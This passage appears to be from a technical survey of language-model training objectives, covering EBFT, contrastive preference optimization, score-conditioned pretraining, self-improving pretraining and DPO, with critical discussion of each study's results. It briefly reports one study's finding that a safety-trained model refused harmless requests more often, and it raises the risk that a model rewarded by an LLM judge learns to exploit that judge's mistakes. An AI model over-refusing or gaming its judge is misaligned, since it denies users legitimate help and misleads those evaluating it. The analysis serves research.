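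The version used in the experiments gives less partial credit. It whitens the features, rescaling them so that a few large ones don't dominate. The researchers compute the rescaling from only four rollouts, and they show that this makes any two rollouts with different features count as completely unrelated, so the diversity term penalises only duplicates. In the example, the exact match now gets 2 and the rewording gets 0, the same as an unrelated continuation. Rewordings still earn credit when no rollout matches exactly. For example, if the rewording is paired with an unrelated rollout with features (0, 1), the rewording gets 1.71 and the unrelated rollout gets −1.03. The researchers acknowledge that this version doesn't minimise any particular loss.

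### Tests on code and translation

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions and, separately, on 40,000 samples of raw Python code. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. They compared EBFT with SFT and reinforcement learning on a checkable reward. For programming questions, the reward was whether the code passed its unit tests, and for translation, it was the BLEU score. They could not use reinforcement learning on raw code because it has no such check.

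| | Before training | SFT | EBFT | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Programming questions** | | | | | |
| Greedy accuracy | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| Solved within 16 attempts | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.749 |
| Validation cross-entropy | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 | 0.389 |
| **Raw code** | | | | | |
| Greedy accuracy | 0.473 | 0.504 | 0.548 | – | – |
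| Validation cross-entropy | 0.631 | 0.501 | 0.499 | – | – |
| **Translation** | | | | | |
| Greedy COMET score | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.697 | 0.724 |
| Validation cross-entropy | 1.870 | 1.782 | 1.670 | 2.454 | 2.311 |

EBFT's gain over SFT on code holds under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so sharper sampling can't explain it. Sharper sampling might explain DFT's gains in mathematics. EBFT also solved more problems within 16 attempts, so its answers had not lost useful variety. Its 1.3-point lead over reinforcement learning in greedy accuracy is too small to mean much on benchmarks of this size, one of which, HumanEval, has only 164 problems.

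The cross-entropy of 0.774 makes reinforcement learning look worse than it needs to, because that run started from the base model and had no penalty for moving away from it. When reinforcement learning started after an epoch of SFT, which is closer to normal practice, it ended with a cross-entropy of 0.389. The InstructGPT and LIMA experiments also found that a higher validation loss doesn't necessarily mean worse responses.

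In translation, EBFT's advantage over SFT came almost entirely from Reddit comments full of slang and typos, where it scored 0.737 against 0.703. SFT was slightly ahead on the other two test sets. The warm-started reinforcement learning model, which was trained on BLEU, had the highest greedy BLEU score, 0.195 against 0.185 for the best EBFT version. In several published examples, the reinforcement learning model translated a sentence into French and then into Portuguese, so part of its lower COMET score may come from failing to stop.

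None of these tests measured human preference, and no LLM judge compared the responses. COMET comes closest to measuring preference, because its developers trained it on human ratings of translations. People want more from an assistant than code that passes unit tests or accurate translations.

### Whether EBFT really beats cross-entropy at its own objective

Jelassi and colleagues emphasise that EBFT reached a lower cross-entropy than SFT without optimising it. The reported cross-entropy of 0.207 doesn't quite support this, because it appears to come from a run that included cross-entropy in its training objective with a weight of 0.1. Without that term, EBFT reached about 0.25, which is still lower than SFT's 0.289, so the result needs an explanation.

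The researchers point out that whitened feature matching approximates part of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of mismatch that behaves like KL divergence when the model is already close to the data. This explains why the two losses can fall together, but not why the indirect method would do better than the direct one. The reward used in practice also differs from the loss in the argument.

A weak SFT baseline could account for some of the gap. The researchers tried four SFT settings, combining two batch sizes with two learning rates (0.000005 held constant and 0.00001 with gradual decay). For EBFT, they used a learning rate of 0.000001 and tried nine combinations of other settings. They list the SFT baseline runs as five epochs long but compare the methods after two. If the SFT result comes from partway through a five-epoch decay, the learning rate was still about two-thirds of its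 peak, and validation loss often falls further as the rate drops. SFT on 100,000 solutions also left greedy accuracy unchanged at 48 per cent.

The translation figures raise further doubts. In a second set of results from the same experiments, the starting model's cross-entropy is 2.567 instead of 1.870, and SFT raised it to 2.692 while EBFT lowered it to 2.399. SFT trains on cross-entropy, so it should at least be able to keep validation loss at its starting value by stopping early. On raw code, the methods were almost equal in the main comparison, and SFT had the lowest cross-entropy across the wider set of runs.

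SFT may also have memorised parts of its training text that don't help on new text, while EBFT's training on varied rollouts may have limited this. Measuring both models' cross-entropy on the training text would help to test this. If SFT's cross-entropy is lower than EBFT's on the training text but higher on held-out text, EBFT generalises better. If SFT's is higher on both, SFT probably needed more or better-tuned training. Until someone runs that comparison with a wider range of learning rates, the result shows that EBFT can improve cross-entropy, but not that it minimises it better than SFT does.

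### Ablations, cost and limits

The researchers tested EBFT with parts removed or replaced. Leaving out whitening and averaging features over all tokens, instead of taking them from the last one, hurt results most. A feature model with random weights was only slightly worse than the pretrained copy, and a larger model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the copy. Since a random network has learned nothing about meaning, its result makes it doubtful that the gains come mainly from comparing meaning. Its features still depend on which tokens a continuation contains, and that may be enough to reward rollouts that resemble the human text.

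Dropping the diversity term makes the loss improper. When the researchers did this without adding cross-entropy, validation loss rose during training. Varying γ between 0 and 0.1 affected validation loss but had little effect on coding accuracy.

The gains held for larger models. On HumanEval, greedy accuracy rose from about 0.35 to 0.49 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 0.37 to 0.60 at 3 billion, and from 0.55 to 0.69 at 7 billion, the largest tested.

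One epoch on the programming questions took half an hour with SFT on a single H100 and about 36 hours with EBFT. Reinforcement learning took 28 hours on two H100s. The EBFT program didn't use a fast generation library, so it could be quicker, but the method needs much more computation than SFT in any case. With four rollouts of 8 tokens for every 8 tokens of human text, the model generates four tokens for each human one. Generating a token takes 2N operations, computing its features 2N and training on it 6N. The total is 40N per human token, nearly seven times the 6N of cross-entropy, not counting the passes over the human text itself.

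The short rollouts also limit how far EBFT can correct the mismatch. Each 8-token rollout starts from a human prefix, so the model never continues from more than seven tokens of its own writing. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, only about 8 per cent of rollouts would contain an error. The trained model's continuations stayed closer to human text at lengths well beyond 8 tokens, but the reward doesn't measure whether an entire answer is correct, complete and well organised, as a reader would judge it.

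Lara and Domingo-Enrich say in a company talk, *New fine-tuning of language models*, that Microsoft already uses EBFT internally to fine-tune models. They give no results from that use.

### Contrasts with automatically made negatives

Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, avoid sampling during training. (An unrelated translation method from 2024 has the same name.) They pair each human response with several negatives, which are alternatives that the loss treats as worse, and make them in four ways:

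- The model writes its own response to the prompt.
- The program takes responses to other prompts in the same batch.
- The model replaces 15 per cent of the tokens in the human response with its own predictions.
- The program cuts the human response short at a random point and adds an end marker.

For each response k, let R(k) be the trained model's probability for it divided by the reference model's. The loss is

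loss = −log [ R(human)^β / Σ R(k)^β ]

where the sum covers the human response and all the negatives, and β was 5. With 11 negatives, every R starts at 1, so the human response has a share of 1/12 and the loss is 2.48. If the human response becomes 65 per cent more probable and the negatives stay the same, the loss falls to 0.64. It falls by the same amount if each negative becomes 39 per cent less probable and the human response doesn't change at all. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is more likely to write like the human example.

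A ranked version also orders the negatives by how similar their embeddings are to the human response's embedding. It applies the loss first to the human response against all the negatives, then to the most similar negative against the rest, and so on.

Feng and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA 3B on half of Dolly, a set of 15,011 instructions with human responses. GPT-3.5 then compared the model's answers with the human responses for 1,000 of the remaining instructions.

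| Training | Win rate against human responses |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 200 further steps | 50.5% |
| CPO with the model's own responses, 200 steps | 56.0% |
| The same, ranked | 64.3% |
| Cross-entropy, 1,000 further steps | 52.2% |
| CPO with a mixture of the other negatives, 1,000 steps | 57.6% |
| The same, ranked | 60.8% |
| Scheduled sampling, 1,000 steps | 27.0% |

The ranking accounted for more than half of the largest gain. Scheduled sampling, an older remedy for exposure bias that replaces some tokens in the training text with the model's own predictions, made results much worse. With GPT-2 XL, ranked CPO raised the win rate only from 47.1 to 50.6 per cent, a gain not much larger than its sampling error.

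These gains may not reflect what people would prefer. GPT-3.5 was the only judge, and Feng and colleagues don't report the length of the answers. Length matters here because negatives that stop too early teach the model to write more, and LLM judges tend to score longer answers higher. The results were also worse on Wikipedia text, where CPO alone lowered the win rate from 50.8 to 45.5 per cent, although it raised the MAUVE score from 0.52 to 0.61. Averaging the weights of the CPO and cross-entropy models brought the win rate to 53.8 per cent, but that was the best of several mixtures.

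Feng and colleagues say that CPO adds very little computation, since it only enlarges the batch and the negatives can be generated once in advance. But with 11 negatives, the model processes 12 responses for every one that SFT processes, which takes about 12 times the computation per training step. They compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, so CPO used much more compute. More steps might not have helped SFT, though, because the starting model had already made about 17 passes over the training examples in its 2,000 steps. A fairer baseline would therefore be the best checkpoint from a well-tuned SFT run.

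CPO also always treats the human response as the best one. In the Dolly test, GPT-3.5 preferred the cross-entropy model's answer to the human one about half the time, so many of the automatic labels may have been wrong by GPT-3.5's standard. The problem gets worse as models improve. A developer who fine-tunes a strong model on mediocre human responses would train it to avoid its own better answers, and could find out only by having someone compare the model's answers with the human ones.

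## Using quality scores during pretraining

The methods covered so far all take human text as the target, so they cannot favour the careful answers that the forum's readers prefer over the curt ones its members mostly write. A developer can supply the missing information by running a scorer over the corpus and using each piece's score to change what the model learns from it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares five ways of doing this against plain cross-entropy. One of them, conditional training, is the basis of much of the later work.

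### Five objectives that use a score

Korbak and colleagues split each document into segments (sentences in prose, lines in code) and used a scorer to assign each segment a reward R.

Filtering keeps only the documents whose average reward is above a threshold and trains the model on them with cross-entropy. These documents are repeated several times to keep the number of training tokens the same.

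Conditional training keeps every document but marks each segment as good or bad.

Unlikelihood training uses cross-entropy on segments that score above the threshold. In the other segments, the loss for each token is −α log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the actual token and α sets the strength of the penalty. This loss falls as the token becomes less probable.

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's cross-entropy by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's reward, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence. Advantage-weighted regression adds an output layer that predicts R at each token, and replaces R in the formula with R minus this prediction. A segment then gets extra weight only if its reward is higher than predicted from the preceding text.

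Suppose careful answers in the forum have a reward of 1 and curt ones 0. Filtering leaves only the careful answers. With reward-weighted regression, the best possible model gives careful answers 54 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 0.5. Its probability for each answer is that answer's share of the data multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the earlier formula for ideal preference training, with the corpus in place of the original model.

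### Conditional training step by step

1. The scorer gives each segment a reward.
2. The program puts a "good" control token before each segment whose reward reaches the threshold and a "bad" one before the rest. Korbak and colleagues left about 1 per cent of sentences unmarked, so that the model also saw ordinary text.
3. The model trains on the marked text with ordinary cross-entropy.
4. To generate, the developer starts the text with the "good" token and sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero, so the model can't switch over.

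The loss is still strictly proper, but the model now learns two distributions, one for text marked good and one for text marked bad. In the forum example, the model also learns from the curt answers, including any facts they contain. After the "good" token, it would write only careful answers if the scorer made no mistakes.

### Results on three kinds of unwanted text

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for each of three tasks:

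| Task | Scorer | What the scorer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding offensive text | Detoxify, a neural classifier | Probability that a sentence is toxic |
| Avoiding personal information | Scrubadub, which combines rules with a name recogniser | Names, email addresses and similar items per character |
| Writing tidy Python | pycodestyle, a code checker | Violations of the PEP8 style guide per character |

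They then sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with the same tools. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after cross-entropy training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. Conditional training also gave the lowest score for personal information, while filtering did best on code style.

To measure lost ability, the researchers fine-tuned the prose models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The average scores were:

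| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training barely hurt results on this measure, but it did reduce coding ability somewhat. On HumanEval, only filtering matched cross-entropy, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

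The training settings may explain some of the poor results. In the toxicity experiment, the reward was minus the probability of toxicity and β was 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still had 37 per cent of the weight of a harmless one. Both weighted methods also used batches 16 times as large as those for cross-entropy, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. This could account for much of the drop in their GLUE scores relative to cross-entropy. In the personal information experiment, where all the batches were the same size, the drop was small or absent.

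Unlikelihood training pushes down the actual token's logit with a gradient equal to the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.9 is pushed down 90 times as hard as one with 0.01. In an offensive sentence, the most predictable tokens are often ordinary words, and the insult may be among the least predictable. The model therefore mostly unlearns normal language. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but also made the model less capable, and it had little effect on personal information or code style. The small effect on code may be because the researchers set the penalty's weight, α, to only 0.01. For personal information α was 1, the same as for toxicity, so a weak penalty can't explain that result.

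Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write ten rounds of prompts meant to provoke unwanted text. Models with conditional training scored up to ten times lower on toxicity and personal information than models trained with cross-entropy. The conditionally trained models' scores still rose with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

### Scoring from the start or correcting afterwards

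The same study compared conditional training from the start with correcting the model later. The researchers trained models with cross-entropy on the first 50 or 90 per cent of the data, then with each of the five objectives on the rest. Neither schedule matched conditional training from the start on any task. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with the best objective over the second half, and 0.0023 with the best one over the last tenth.

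The model that used scores throughout saw two or ten times as much scored text, which explains part of this advantage. Late conditional training was also at a disadvantage because adding two new control tokens to a trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, a third of the shorter run. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning as a correction but left it out because it did worse than the supervised methods. The experiment shows that using more scores from an early stage helps a small model, but not that scored pretraining can replace current post-training.

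### Newer models trained on scored text

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces control tokens to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes for their source. Recent work has changed what the tokens describe and how developers use them.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) put a score for educational quality before each document while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the score was given to a tenth of a point, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark accuracy that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. Scores rounded to whole points did not help, perhaps because the corpus contained only documents that rounded to 3 or more, which left three levels. At the end of training, average accuracy was 46.7 per cent with ordinary training, 47.3 with the finer score and 47.7 with the document's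 web address instead. Fan and colleagues tested the models with an empty label rather than a high score, so they measured how fast a model learns, not whether a high score makes it write better.

A tag can also mark only the bad text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score. They inserted a tag into harmful passages and, when the model generated text, used a search that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag. Attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent without the safety measures. Those measures also included filtering the corpus, rewriting harmful text, and adding refusals and moral lessons, so the figures don't show how much the tag contributed. The finished model also refused harmless requests somewhat more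 often.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the good-or-bad mark with 844 features that describe the coming text. They derived the features from a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. A separate encoder passes the features to the model, and the text can't alter them. Castillo and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than comparable open models controlled by prompts, and withstood adversarial prompts better. The features don't measure what people like, so a developer would still need judgements to decide which ones to switch on.

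### Self-improving pretraining

A fixed score can only change how much the model learns from existing text. In self-improving pretraining, a method that researchers at Meta released in January 2026, an already trained model writes better text and judges the new model's attempts. The researchers have since revised the paper as *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026).

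The program cuts each document into chunks of 128 tokens. The current chunk is the suffix, and everything before it is the prefix. There are up to three kinds of candidate for continuing the prefix:

- the original suffix
- a rewrite of the suffix by a post-trained model
- one or more rollouts from the model in training

For their safety experiments, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy safe suffixes word for word and replace unsafe ones with safe continuations. This rewriter leaves the prefix unchanged, so the new model learns how to respond to unsafe text, which it could not learn from a fully cleaned corpus.

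A post-trained model then judges the candidates. For quality, it compares them in pairs, and each candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. If the original beats both of two rollouts and the first rollout beats the second, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. For safety or factuality, the judge also rates each candidate separately.

The researchers tested two ways of updating the model. Online DPO takes the best and worst candidates as a preference pair (the original and the second rollout in the example) and raises the probability of the best relative to the worst. The next section explains its loss. The other way is to train with cross-entropy on only the best candidate, which is the same as ordinary pretraining when the original suffix wins. Early in training the originals and rewrites usually win, and rollouts win more often as the model improves.

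Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues note that other recent work rewards models during pretraining for predicting the next token or tokens, but this reward is not based on human judgement.

### Results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters

The main experiments continued training a pretrained Llama 2 model for 2,000 steps, using online DPO with 16 rollouts per prefix. The quality figures are win rates against the starting model, and the other figures are average scores on sets of tests.

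| Training goal | Starting model | Further cross-entropy training | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The factuality score rose by 15.3 points, or 36.2 per cent of its starting value, and the safety score by 14.2 points, or 18.5 per cent. No people took part in these evaluations. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the quality test, using the same instructions it had been given as the judge in training. When the fine-tuned Llama model was the training judge instead, with 8 rollouts, the trained model's win rate, still judged by GPT-OSS-120B, was 72.1 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent when GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge. GPT-OSS-120B may be the better judge, but the trained model may also have learned to write what GPT-OSS-120B in particular scores highly.

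Greedy decoding may also have increased the win rate. The trained models' test continuations were generated this way, which often makes a small base model repeat itself. A separate coherence score, based mainly on repetition, rose from 50.1 to 87.9. If the starting model also used greedy decoding, better sampling settings might have narrowed the gap.

Scores on tests without an LLM judge also improved, but by less. After training for quality, average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 50.8 per cent, compared with 47.6 for the starting model and 46.8 after further cross-entropy training. After training for factuality, accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 22.4 to 27.7 per cent.

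None of the three main results used rewrites. The safety experiments show what rewrites and rollouts each contribute:

| Training | Quality after ordinary prefixes | Quality after unsafe prefixes | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on originals | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Cross-entropy on rewrites | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Cross-entropy on the better of a rewrite and a rollout | 49.0 | 51.8 | 85.0 |
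| Online DPO, original and 1 rollout | 55.7 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| Online DPO, original and 16 rollouts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

Cross-entropy on rewrites achieved about two-thirds of the best safety gain over the starting model, without rollouts or a judge during training. Choosing the best candidate did not increase this gain. Only online DPO, which also uses the worst candidate, produced the large gains in quality.

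Safety scores mean little without a measure of quality. A model trained on its own single rollouts, with no judge, scored 99.5 for safety because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols.

The experiments from scratch have the same problem. After 21,000 steps, the cross-entropy model had a safety score of 85.2, higher than the original Llama model's, but it won only 1.3 per cent of quality comparisons against that model. Training on rewrites raised safety to 96.7 and the win rate to 1.6 per cent. Training on the better of a rewrite and a rollout raised safety to 97.5 and the win rate to 32.4 per cent, a large improvement on a very weak baseline. If the batches were as large as in the main experiments, each model was trained on about 690 million suffix tokens, a fifth of what Korbak and colleagues used for a model less than a tenth the size. It is unclear whether the advantage would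 last through a full pretraining run.

### The cost of scoring a corpus

Scoring a corpus once with an M-parameter scorer increases the compute needed to train an N-parameter model on it by a fraction 2M/(6N) = M/(3N), based on the operation counts given earlier.

| Scorer | Operations per token | Addition to training a model with 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 0.2 billion | about 2% |
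| 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | about 190% |

The second figure covers only the judge's reading of the text and excludes any explanation it writes. Korbak and colleagues say that scoring adds little compute, which is true for large models. In their toxicity experiment, however, the scorer was as large as the model, so scoring added about a third to the training compute. Conditional training also lengthens the text by one token per segment, or about 4 per cent for sentences of 25 tokens.

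Developers can store the scores and reuse them in every later run, so even a scorer that needs a lot of compute may be worth using. They can also have a large model label a sample, then train a small classifier on those labels. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes an even lighter option, a classifier built with fastText, a simple text-classification tool. It takes far less compute to run than scorers based on language models.

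The rewritten text can also be reused. Reading and rewriting every token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes nearly four times as much compute as training the 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rewritten text, not counting the prefixes.

Rollouts change throughout training, so the judge has to score new ones at every step. In Meta's main safety run, the 8-billion-parameter judge compared 17 candidates in pairs, which makes 136 comparisons per prefix. Even if the judge processes the shared prefix only once, reading the two continuations in each pair takes about 520 times the compute of cross-entropy training on the original 128 tokens. The judge also repeated its evaluations five times and wrote out its reasoning, which added to the compute. Generating the 16 rollouts takes only about five times the compute of cross-entropy training. The researchers tried comparing every candidate with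 a single one, which needs far fewer judgements but gave worse results. They acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining and argue that it may become worthwhile as compute grows and new text runs out.

### What happens when the scorer is wrong

The effect of random scoring errors depends on how common good text is. Suppose a scorer labels 90 per cent of good text and 90 per cent of bad text correctly, and the model learns the labelled data perfectly.

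| Share of wanted text in the corpus | Share of wanted text after the "good" token |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 5% | 32% |

If 1 per cent of the corpus is toxic, this scorer reduces toxic output to about a ninth of its former rate. But the model still writes something less than excellent two times in three if only 5 per cent of the corpus is excellent. Offensive text is a favourable case for conditional training because it is rare in most corpora, so the results of Korbak and colleagues may not carry over to a quality that few documents have. More data doesn't help, because the scorer's errors are part of the distribution that the model learns. A stricter threshold can help, and it is more practical with conditional training than with filtering, because the model still learns from the text marked bad, which filtering would discard.

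Systematic errors in quality scores are harder to notice. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. They tested three classifiers that developers use to select educational text, and 5 to 7 per cent of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing. A model trained on such scores would learn to associate quality with an encyclopedic tone, whether or not its users like that tone.

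Part of the problem was the labels used to train such classifiers. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a language model given the same instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose the pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

A classifier's training examples don't fully determine what it selects. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that classifiers trained to tell a small high-quality set from ordinary web text favour the part of that set that least resembles the web. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that quality classifiers can remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language. Filtering keeps that text from the model, while conditional training includes it but teaches the model to avoid writing that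 way after the "good" token. Avoiding it would raise the model's score in tests that use the same scorer, and both Korbak and colleagues and the Meta researchers relied on such tests.

Rollouts add the risk that the model will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Before it was trained for the task, Meta's Llama judge tended to score continuations that seemed complete above those that fitted the prefix. A model rewarded by that judge could have learned to conclude every passage within 128 tokens.

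A mistake in the scores also costs more to fix in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because the developer may have to repeat the whole run. Castillo and colleagues give this as a reason for using many general features instead of a few hand-picked labels. Another suggestion, on the Alignment Forum page for *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, is to test and improve the scorer in fine-tuning experiments before using it in pretraining. Before either step, the developer should have people judge a few hundred segments that the scorer marked good, without seeing the marks. The share they accept is roughly the highest share of acceptable text that the model can produce after the "good" token. They should also read some segments marked bad, because a dialect or style that the scorer wrongly rejects will show up only there.

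## Learning from pairs of responses

Quality scores let a developer decide how much a model learns from existing text. A preference pair adds a judgement that the text lacks, namely which of two responses a reader prefers. In the forum where 70 per cent of answers are curt, nine readers in ten would pick a careful answer over a curt one. Most methods for training on pairs descend from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). DPO replaces the reward model, critic and rollouts of earlier preference training with one loss on a fixed set of pairs.

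### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

P(1 over 2) = exp r(1) / (exp r(1) + exp r(2)) = σ(r(1) − r(2))

When two responses have the same reward, each is equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90 per cent chance. The forum's readers preferred careful answers to curt ones 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2.

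The model puts all responses on one scale. If people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time and B to C equally often, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. These multiply to 9 to 1, so people should prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time. Real choices can break this rule, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if a different quality decides each comparison. Annotators can also disagree with one another. If half of them always want the short answer and half always want the long one, the two answers get equal rewards, just as they would if nobody cared about length, so pairwise choices alone can't reveal the two groups.

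### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same goal as training with a reward model, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over responses y from the trained model p, of

r(y) − β log( p(y) / ref(y) )

where ref is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from p to ref. The ideal result is the formula that Tan and colleagues used to relate probability and quality:

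p\*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging the formula for p\* to isolate the reward gives r(y) = β log( p\*(y)/ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the first expression and averaging leaves β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*). Only the second term depends on the trained model p, and it reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p\*, which is why p\* is ideal.

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. Earlier methods therefore searched for p\* by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model and applying cross-entropy to people's choices gives the DPO loss:

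loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(w)/ref(w) ) − log( p(l)/ref(l) ) ] )

Here w is the preferred response and l is the rejected one. The program needs only four numbers per pair, the log probability of each response under each model.

Suppose β is 0.1, a common choice. Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the preferred response then gains 2 nats of log probability and the rejected one loses 3, the difference between the two changes is 5 nats, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 5) = 0.474.

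The gradient raises the preferred response's log probability and lowers the rejected one's with equal strength, β σ(−β × gap). The strength is 0.05 at the start, 0.038 at a gap of 5 nats and 0.0007 at 50 nats, so pairs the model already separates have little further influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. In the forum, DPO's ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of a careful answer by 9^(1/β). It writes careful answers 79 per cent of the time at β = 1, 97 per cent at β = 0.5 and practically always at β = 0.1. These rates don't match the readers' nine-to-one split, and when β is small, the minority who like curt answers would almost never get one.

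### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 4 nats and the rejected one's by 9, the gap is again 5 nats and the loss 0.474, although the preferred response is 55 times less likely than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. Several groups had already observed it and blamed long responses, conflicting examples or the SFT stage before DPO.

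Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers and showed that none of these causes is necessary. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. That drop was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "Yes". The preferred answer's probability also fell without an SFT stage.

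The cause is how the model represents similar tokens. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector and the network's internal vector for the context. In an invented example, the output vectors are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0.2) for "No" and (−1.2, −0.2) for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of their difference, (0.2, 0.4). One step of that size changes the logit of "Yes" by +0.20, "No" by −0.12 and "Never" by −0.32. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes", the opposite answer, gains on both.

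For longer responses, Razin and colleagues sum the internal vectors over each response's tokens, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and in two common preference datasets the pairs with high scores contributed most to the fall. The derivation assumes that training can move each internal vector freely, but the score still identified the harmful pairs better than other similarity measures did.

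When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Two refusals of the same request, one worded better than the other, are the kind of similar pair for which the theory predicts this shift.

### Keeping the preferred response likely

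Removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than changing the loss. A developer who needs to keep all the data has two other options.

One is to add cross-entropy on the preferred response, with a weight α. The other is to replace DPO with a loss that depends on each response's own change in probability. Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), from Chen, He and colleagues (2024) in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, is such a loss. With R(y) = β log( p(y)/ref(y) ), its version for pairs is

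loss = −log σ(R(w)) − ½ log σ(−R(w)) − ½ log σ(−R(l))

The first term raises the probability of the preferred response, and the second limits that increase. Their sum is smallest when R(w) is log 2, which at β = 0.1 means a gain of 6.9 nats in log-probability. The third term lowers the probability of the rejected response.

| Change in log probability (preferred, rejected) | DPO | DPO plus cross-entropy (α = 0.05) | NCA |
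|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| +2, −3 | 0.474 | 0.374 | 1.274 |
| −4, −9 | 0.474 | 0.674 | 1.340 |

The third column includes only the change in cross-entropy since training began. Both repairs favour the outcome in which the preferred response gains probability. But under both, the loss in the last row is still lower than with no training, so they discourage the fall in that probability without ruling it out. The added cross-entropy would rule out this particular outcome only if α exceeded 0.055. That is greater than the strength of DPO's own initial push on the preferred response, so ordinary SFT would supply more than half of the upward push.

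In practice, Chen and colleagues found that preferred responses became more likely with NCA and less likely with DPO. They trained two Mistral models on pairs of reasoning solutions and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
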